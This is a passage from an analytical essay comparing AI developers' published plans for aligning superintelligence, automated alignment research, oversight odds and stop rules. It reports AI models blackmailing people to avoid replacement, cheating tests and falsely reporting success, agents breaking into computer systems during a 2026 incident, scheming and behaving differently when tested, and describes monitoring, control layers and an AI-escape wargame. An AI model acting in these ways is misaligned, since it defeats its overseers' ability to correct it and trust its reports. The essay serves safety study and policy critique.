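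That last option addresses danger from users but would do little about a misaligned model, which could still act inside OpenAI or put flaws into the tools it designs. OpenAI also says it believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but acknowledges that this is "not yet proven". *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a single-author reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomes the page but objects to both the strategy and how OpenAI communicates it.

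Pachocki is more specific about the methods and their weaknesses. In one common method, a grader, usually another AI, rewards a model during training for following a written set of principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. During the 2026 incident described earlier, for example, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into computer systems, against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. In the other method, the developer shapes the text a model learns from so that the model starts out with good tendencies, but enough training on very hard goals can then teach it to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

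Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends on checking the results. It has mainly relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that reading the chain of thought is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and more capable even without writing it down.

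Between September and December 2026, OpenAI published a series of more practical documents. One of them, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Still, the proposal moves the safety check to before a model finishes training. This is an improvement because OpenAI's agents caused the 2026 incident during training and evaluation, not after release.

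OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models. Probes read the model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Human staff respond to the findings. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. The system is a form of control, since it could stop a misaligned agent but would not make the agent better aligned.

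In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI adds sandboxes, which are sealed test environments, to these layers and assigns different safeguards to research, internal use and public release. The most recent document, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), covers three kinds of measurement: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It explains what each can reveal and discusses their limits, including that models may recognise they are being tested. *Research and releases*, OpenAI's list of recent safety work, includes a framework for disclosing misalignment, with six initial reports. Outsiders can learn more from such reports than from general assurances, because each describes something that went wrong.

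Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, than GPT-5. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. This shows that the framework can lead to extra conditions on a commercially important product, though OpenAI itself decided that the conditions were sufficient.

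OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

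The revision changes less than the new headings suggest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A superintelligence would face many difficult cases, including some that no person had thought of.

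OpenAI has said less about when it would stop. Pachocki writes that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI says that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", without saying who these people are or what would make them pause. OpenAI also supports global standards for when development should slow or stop, and four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI promised that concrete proposals for pacing frontier AI development would come "soon".

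OpenAI's documents describe the danger and the tools frankly, and Pachocki's essay is more candid about failing methods than most companies' publications. But the documents contain no rule connecting the danger to the tools. For example, an OpenAI employee couldn't learn from them whether training the next model would still be allowed if chain-of-thought monitoring became useless.

### Google DeepMind

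Google DeepMind's main document is its safety team's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It divides the risks into four areas according to what causes the harm:

- misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm
- misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend
- mistakes, in which the AI causes harm without realising it
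- structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault

The researchers concentrate on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, they want to identify dangerous capabilities early and keep them from the wrong people through security, restricted access and monitoring. They expect ordinary safety engineering to help with mistakes, and leave structural risks largely to others. This is reasonable for a technical paper, but the paper is therefore not a complete plan. One structural risk, for example, is that people could gradually hand decisions over to AI systems and permanently lose control, even if no system disobeyed.

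The researchers propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge work they could not evaluate alone. The second, in case training fails, is to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as the developer would with an employee who might be a spy. A safety case could rest on either the model's good intentions or its inability to do serious harm.

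The second line of defence makes the approach more robust because the developer does not have to be right about alignment. But it weakens as models improve, since the monitors must understand what the model is doing. The paper mainly addresses AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, which falls short of superintelligence. The paper says such AI might arrive by 2030, so it focuses on methods that developers can quickly add to current training. It describes open problems throughout and does not claim to have a solution.

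Google DeepMind's interpretability team studies the computations inside AI models. It had hoped to reverse-engineer these computations in detail, but made less progress than it wanted. In December 2025, the team announced a shift to specific problems that matter for AGI safety, such as detecting when a model is deceiving people (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It now checks its methods against tasks with measurable results.

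A good research programme should drop an approach that is not working, and partial methods may still catch a dangerous model. But the most ambitious version of interpretability would have let developers read a model's goals directly, which would have solved much of the problem of models that behave well only during tests. Developers can no longer assume in their plans that this ability will be available in time.

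Google DeepMind's official policy is its Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company has updated the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used internally, but found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google DeepMind also has a detailed research agenda, which is not tied to any decisions.

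### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta's 2026 safety framework is a substantial improvement on what it had before. The Future of Life Institute credits it with explaining in more detail how Meta identifies risks and works out how they might lead to harm. Meta also pays outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Under the framework, Meta evaluates the risk of loss of control before deploying a model. The Institute counts these provisions among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety, but still wants measurable thresholds and an audit of whether Meta follows the framework.

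Zuckerberg's letter describes the outcome Meta wants, a personal superintelligence for everyone, and the framework describes some of the possible failures. Meta has not explained in either document how it would reach that outcome while avoiding those failures. Giving everyone a superintelligence would make loss of control harder to prevent, because Meta would have to keep millions of separate systems under oversight instead of a few in its own data centres.

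Microsoft comes closest to describing how a superintelligence should behave towards people who want to correct it. Outsiders could test whether models follow the rules in its draft code of conduct, at least if the models are too weak to fake compliance. But the code is addressed to the models, so an executive who trained a model that broke these rules would not have violated it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers more of the company's own decisions. Under it, Microsoft tracks risks from weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and must pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

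xAI has a published framework, but it does not do much. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment, no data on whether its models can do AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. One threshold in xAI's August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* shows the problem. To address loss of control, xAI used a test of whether a model lies under pressure and accepted any rate of dishonesty below one in two. A model that lied 40% of the time would have passed. Measuring honesty is a good idea, and a number is easier to criticise than a vague promise, but this one would not reassure anybody who had to rely on the model's account of its own work.

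### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence has the most ambitious goal but has published one of the shortest accounts of how to reach it. In its June 2024 launch statement, the company said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure its safety "always remains ahead". It planned to treat capabilities and safety as engineering problems and to avoid the pressure of selling products along the way.

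A company without products has the advantage that no customers are pushing it to release a model early, but it also gets less of the practical experience that OpenAI relies on. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now considered it more important to release AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like. The company has not explained how it would measure whether safety was ahead of capabilities, and without a measure, its promise to keep safety ahead cannot restrain it.

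### Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral

These four companies have published the least. The Future of Life Institute had found no full safety framework at any of them by 3 June 2026, when it stopped collecting evidence.

All of these companies do little, but some do more than others. Z.ai builds some safety research into its products and has some ways to respond to incidents and handle threats from models it uses internally. Its unpublished strategy may go further. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that makes its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, and discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. The Institute lists no comparable progress for DeepSeek. It found that leaders at Mistral, the European company in the group, consistently play down frontier risk and have set out no strategy for alignment or control.

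Mistral's leaders could reply that a company that does not expect to build superintelligence soon does not need a plan for it. That would be a fair reply from a company well behind the frontier, if it said at what point it would need one. Alibaba cannot give the same reply, because its chief executive has named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

All four companies also release models with open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. This lets independent researchers study the models freely, but the developer cannot recall a model once people have copies, or prevent them from removing its safeguards. Safety work on these models therefore has to be finished before release, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can still correct some mistakes afterwards.

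### The published plans compared

The table compares the developers on five of the six parts of a plan. It leaves out the people and computing power assigned to each step, because none of the documents described above gives figures for them. "Partly" means the company has published something relevant but left out details that outsiders would need to judge whether it was keeping to the plan.

| Developer | Outcome it wants | Failures to prevent | Steps in order | Evidence before each step | Response if a step fails |
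|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Google DeepMind | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Microsoft | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| xAI | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
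| Alibaba | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No | No | No |

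## Using AI systems to align their successors

OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to align an AI system about as capable as their own researchers, then have it do much of the work of aligning superintelligence. This approach is called automated alignment research.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out a typical version of the strategy:

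1. The developer builds an AI agent that can write code, run experiments and design tests. It confirms that the agent is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of the agent work with human researchers on aligning the next, slightly more capable agent.
3. Together they estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer puts the next agent to work, including on its own successor.
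5. People hand over more of the research each time, until the agents are better than they are at all of it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that using AI systems to do alignment research is a better route than relying on human researchers alone. An aligned system at the level of the best human researchers should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it would work much faster than people do. Speed matters because AI may soon accelerate the research that makes systems more capable. If people still had to do all the safety research, they would probably run out of time.

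### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI publicly adopted this strategy in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team a fifth of its computing power. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, describes the aim as building a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at human level and help solve the rest of the problem within four years.

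Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic to work on the same problem. The team's end shows how easily a developer can withdraw the people and computing power the strategy depends on. It is not evidence that the strategy fails, because the team lasted less than a year.

OpenAI has since set new dates for automating AI research in general, whereas Superalignment was meant to automate alignment research in particular. In October 2025, Sam Altman thought it plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A system that met these goals might speed up capabilities research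 more than alignment research.

For the strategy to work, five things have to be true:

- The developer can trust the first system with the work.
- The system is good at alignment research, and not only at making AI more capable.
- People can check its results.
- Alignment keeps pace with capability.
- Methods that work on weaker systems carry over to superintelligence.

### Trusting the first system

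*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives the best evidence that developers can trust the first system. Anthropic runs automated audits in which one AI system puts the model under test in a situation that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges what it does. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Simple fixes were often enough. Some earlier models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced, but after Anthropic added training data aimed at such behaviour, the rate of blackmail in its tests fell to about zero and stayed there. Leike also points out that an automated alignment researcher would work in its supervisors' own field, so they could understand what it was doing.

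A model might behave well in an audit only because it recognises the audit. Leike's best guess is that this effect is real but small. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. When it removed the data, the model became less aware and less misaligned. This is reassuring about Opus 4.5, but Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models. Even supervisors who could understand an agent's work may not do so in time, as the 2026 incident at OpenAI showed.

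Some evaluations test directly whether models sabotage safety research. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses scenarios in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. Testers vary whether the research concerns safety, and whether it would change or replace the tested model or a different one. They can then see whether the model undermines safety work in particular, and whether it does so only when the research would replace it.

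Testing one agent at a time may not be enough, because developers would run their automated researchers in teams. Anthropic researchers have found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

If a developer can't rule out that an AI system is scheming, it can still try to get useful research from the system by monitoring it closely and limiting what it can access. Carlsmith finds this option "quite scary". A scheming system could sabotage its research, and it could also hold back its best ideas, which is harder to notice.

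### Skill at alignment research

AI systems are already good at some alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A training method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

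Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents had used only one pair of small models and one dataset, so the researchers then tried their methods elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, though another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but so far the experiment has succeeded only on small models.

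In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a broader set of ten known problems, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model and testing them on public benchmarks.

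The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. Reward hacking means gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a developer can afford many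 more attempts by agents.

In one small-scale version of a handover, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. The experiment also covered only the ten known problems.

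Unlike all these tasks, much alignment research doesn't come with a score. Carlsmith distinguishes research that improves a metric, research that works like ordinary science, and conceptual research, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He is optimistic about automating the first two kinds and using them to help with the third. Leike reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on tasks that are hard to judge, but made little progress and didn't really know why.

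Leike replies that researchers can turn more of alignment research into measurable problems, and that agents with poor judgement can compensate by trying many ideas. Such work could still help a great deal. But capability research already has many measurable goals, so the same agents will probably speed it up at least as much.

### Checking the results

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leike argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Someone who could not have found a mathematical proof may still be able to follow it. Wen and colleagues likewise reported that understanding and verifying their agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

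Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important results cannot be tested directly, even if no agent is scheming, because a developer cannot safely give a dangerous system the chance to do harm and see what happens. The developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone must judge how much they can infer from it about the dangerous system.

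Someone must also combine the evidence. Suppose agents write ten papers, each giving some reason to think the next system is safe. The combined case is strong if the reasons are independent, but much weaker than it looks if all ten papers assume the same mistaken theory of how models behave. A reader could check every paper without noticing the shared mistake.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find:

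- Training rewards agents for research that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. An agent might, for example, give a test file a name that tells the model under test what is being tested.
- Copies of one model share blind spots, so having one copy check another helps less than having a second person check.
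- Agents can produce more research than people have time to read.

Their examples from current models are less subtle. When a programming task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. These figures show that agents' research can look finished when it is not. They are not evidence that undetectable errors are common, because reviewers can catch errors like these fairly easily.

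In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists once believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. In alignment, researchers might not discover a mistake until they release a misaligned system. More automated research would not necessarily help, because it could add evidence with the same flaw.

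Developers can test an agent's judgement before relying on it. Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests withholding everything after a certain year from an agent's training, then checking whether it can forecast later events and make discoveries that people made later. An agent that did well would deserve more trust on questions nobody has answered. But nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so the test can't include that task, and the developer would still have to assume that good judgement about other subjects extends to it.

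### Keeping pace with capability

Anthropic says it wants to automate alignment research so that this research can keep pace with AI development. If AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors, people working without AI would fall behind. The low cost of agents makes it reasonable to hope that automated alignment research can keep up. Carlsmith adds that the difficulty of checking AI systems' work also slows capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it.

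In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt says that for each gain in capability, a developer must spend extra effort keeping its systems aligned and wise enough to trust, and he compares this effort to a tax. He thinks it could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capability. He expects it to fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, because alignment work depends more on thinking and less on computing power than capability work does.

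Chen and colleagues are less sure that alignment will keep up. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took only about half an hour of training to test. More serious failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, and researchers would need many such runs to study them. Alignment would then still improve, but more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

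OpenAI has not claimed that alignment research will keep pace with capability research. In a September 2026 post quoted by Fortune, the company wrote that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). If alignment falls behind, the strategy works only if the developer slows its capability research, and whether it can do so depends on its lead over rivals.

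### Reaching superintelligence

Under this strategy, each system only has to align one slightly more capable than itself. Greenblatt hopes the process will correct its own errors, because a system that was sufficiently aligned, wise and competent would try to make its successor more so. The first system would therefore not have to be perfect. He puts the chance that such systems would manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and a lead of perhaps a month.

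Greenblatt's figure leaves out much of the difficulty because it assumes that the first systems are not scheming and that tests of their behaviour are not misleading. He says it is unclear whether such a process exists or how easy it is to start. His estimate is therefore best read as confidence in the later handovers if the first one goes well.

Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on systems weaker than people. In later handovers, a system's work will at some point become too complex for people to judge, even if that system is only slightly more capable than the one before. A method that depends on human judgement could work well until then and fail afterwards. Small steps in capability help only if something other than human judgement can take over the checking by that point.

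### The arithmetic of handovers

Small chances of failure accumulate over many handovers. Suppose it takes 20 handovers to reach superintelligence, and each preserves alignment with probability 0.99, given that all the earlier ones did. The probability that all 20 preserve alignment is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. If the probability at each handover is 0.95, the overall probability falls to about 0.36. For a developer to be 99% sure that all 20 will succeed, the chance of failure at each handover must be no more than about 1 in 2,000.

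The number 20 is an illustration, and nobody knows how many handovers there would be. The calculation is valid only if the handovers are independent or if, as here, 0.95 is the chance that each handover succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If 0.95 were instead each handover's overall chance of success, and the failures could be related, the chance that all 20 succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It would be 0.95 if every failure had the same cause, such as a training method that either works throughout or never does.

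Related failures can therefore make the chain of handovers more likely to succeed, but they also make its chance of success harder to estimate. Suppose a developer uses three tests, each of which misses a misaligned system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot, all three could miss it 10% of the time, and a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of a miss by a factor of 100. Even 15 successful handovers would be weak evidence of safety if the shared flaw appeared only once systems became too capable for people to check.

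Correcting errors makes a chain of handovers much more likely to succeed. If each handover fails 5% of the time, but the developer notices and repairs four out of five failures before they do serious harm, the effective failure rate falls to 1%. Over 20 handovers, the chance that none fails without being repaired rises from 0.36 to 0.82. Retraining a system after an alarm, as in the "bumpers" proposal from Anthropic's Sam Bowman, is meant to provide this benefit. It does not help with failures that nobody notices, and an undetected misaligned system would go on to help assess its successor.

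The chance of failure may also rise over successive handovers. If it rises steadily from 1% at the first handover to 10% at the twentieth, the probability that all twenty succeed is about 0.32, even though the early handovers look very safe.

### An attempt to measure the odds

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such probabilities from experiments. Scalable oversight is the use of weaker AI systems, or people with AI help, to supervise stronger systems. The researchers modeled it as a game between an overseer, called Guard, and a usually stronger opponent, called Houdini, that tries to defeat the oversight.

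They borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. An AI system's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability. In the researchers' model, the rating stays flat while the system is too weak to play properly, then rises linearly with ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

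They ran four games with language models and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini's general ability were 400 points above the first Guard's. The gap could be split into several steps, with each successfully overseen system becoming the next Guard. As in the handover calculation, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives the results for the best number of steps.

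| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate result is less encouraging than it looks. In all four games, success generally became less likely as the gap in ability grew.

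In every game except Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, and a wide gap in ability was easier to manage in several small steps than in one. Where the opponent had the advantage at equal ability, extra steps did not help. A developer should therefore find out whether its overseers have the advantage at equal ability before it relies on many steps.

The percentages are weak evidence about real systems because the games were simple, the researchers told the models to act as adversaries, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now far behind the frontier. Engels and colleagues also measured only single steps and acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. Their method is more useful than the percentages, since a developer could use it to measure its own monitors and publish the results.

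They also suggest expressing the risk as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still having control falls to one half. That takes about 14 handovers if each has a 5% chance of failure, and about 69 if each has a 1% chance. A developer that expects AI to design new generations faster and faster would reach either number sooner.

### Leike and Hubinger on how hard alignment is

Two of Anthropic's leading alignment researchers disagree about how much the recent progress proves. Leike thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Evan Hubinger is more worried, although his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

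Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of alignment difficulty. Developers can succeed by finding bad behaviour and training it away if alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, but they need to do much more if it is as hard as the Apollo programme. Hubinger thinks the evidence has not ruled out the harder case, because developers have not yet encountered the problems that would make alignment hard.

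People can still read and understand what current models do, so they haven't had to supervise something they can't understand. Models have sometimes pretended to be aligned, but their written reasoning usually revealed it. More capable models may hide the pretense better.

Of the threats he has listed, Hubinger worries most about training AI to pursue results in the world over long periods. An AI chief executive trained to make a business profitable over several years would learn that money, influence and staying in operation are useful. It might develop lasting goals of its own and behave well during training to protect them. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave a 20–25% chance that this kind of training would prove catastrophic. He had cut his estimate for pretraining from 5–10% to 1–5%.

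He calls automated alignment research "a very good plan" but gives four reasons for people to work on the hard problems now. Automation will be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive. Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them. People who have never worked on a problem will find it difficult to direct an AI system working on it or to judge its results. And a developer in a race may run out of time if it leaves everything to the end.

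Leike agrees that aligning superintelligence is an unsolved problem, and that many current methods will stop working in the same way once people can't understand what models do. He is optimistic because he thinks developers only need a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it better than they would. He reasons that if people could eventually have solved the problem, that system can too.

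The disagreement is largely about whether the automated researcher or the hard problems will come first. Leike's evidence is strong for misbehaviour that auditors can recognise, which Hubinger also expects developers to handle. It is less informative about systems trained to pursue goals for months, and a good automated researcher might have to be such a system, because research projects often last that long. Leike could still be right if developers can get enough alignment research from agents that work on short, well-defined tasks, as in the Anthropic experiments.

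Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's overall approach looks good if the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

Researchers can gather evidence on this before the dangerous systems exist. Hubinger wants more work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares them to the fruit flies that biologists use. Because researchers know what is wrong with the model, they can see whether a test finds the flaw and whether a treatment removes it. Hubinger would next use model organisms to study training over long periods. If automated researchers repeatedly failed to find or repair the flaws in such models, a developer would have good reason not to trust them with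 a real successor.

In September 2026, Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is consistent with his support for automated research. The research might produce a solution, or it might show that nobody knows how to align the next system. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the second outcome from undetected error because the developer would know it had failed. It could then avoid disaster by not building the next system, but the strategy does not require it to stop.

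## When a developer would stop, and who decides

If automated research showed that nobody knew how to align the next system, the developer would still have to decide not to build it. With a stop rule, the developer makes that decision in advance. The rule has four parts: a trigger, someone who decides whether the trigger has occurred, an action such as halting a training run, and a condition for resuming.

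US stock exchanges follow such a rule. They halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% before late afternoon. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this example because the exchanges set the threshold while everyone is calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

AI developers have no index of danger, but they could still specify all four parts. For example, a developer might have its head of security halt training whenever a model copies itself to a computer outside the company. Training would resume only after an outside assessor had confirmed how the model copied itself.

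### Commitments and intentions

A commitment restricts what a developer can do, and others can tell if the developer breaks it, whereas an intention only describes what the developer expects to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but the trigger is a change in Anthropic's beliefs, and he does not say what evidence would cause that change. Jakub Pachocki's statement that OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed" has the same weakness.

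A commitment is weaker if the developer can change it quickly. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect, so its board could remove a rule on the day that rule would have stopped a training run. If Anthropic had to give several months' notice, its staff and the public would have time to object.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

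In the first version of the policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

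This was close to a real stop rule. It had a trigger (a model that needed safeguards Anthropic lacked), an action and a condition for resuming. But Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for level 4 and above, the levels that mattered most for superintelligence. It promised to write those for level 4 before it reached level 3.

For more than two years, Anthropic kept its promise to pause but changed the rules around it. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

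Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. For instance, it argued that the main danger at level 3 was misuse of a model by large numbers of people, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. Still, one weakness of self-imposed rules is that the company can adjust them just before they become burdensome, and outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now writes of its stricter recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company can do that, so the clarification does not replace the promise. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026.

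### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic attributed the change in February 2026 to three problems. The first was that thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

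Another problem was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the US government in particular had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

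Ambiguity is a good reason to improve the tests, but it does not require a developer to give up the promise. Anthropic had already responded reasonably by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. The practical problem is a stranger reason to drop a pause rule, since a pause matters most when the developer cannot build adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's better argument is that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace of AI development and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be right, but the argument depends on what rivals would do, which the pause might influence.

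In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. His objection holds even if the new policy is wiser, because a company that withdraws a commitment when circumstances change gives people less reason to believe its next one, including any promise it makes to a rival in exchange for a joint pause.

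### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the promise with competitor-contingent clauses, which are terms that make a safety commitment depend on what rivals do. Two of them can require a delay:

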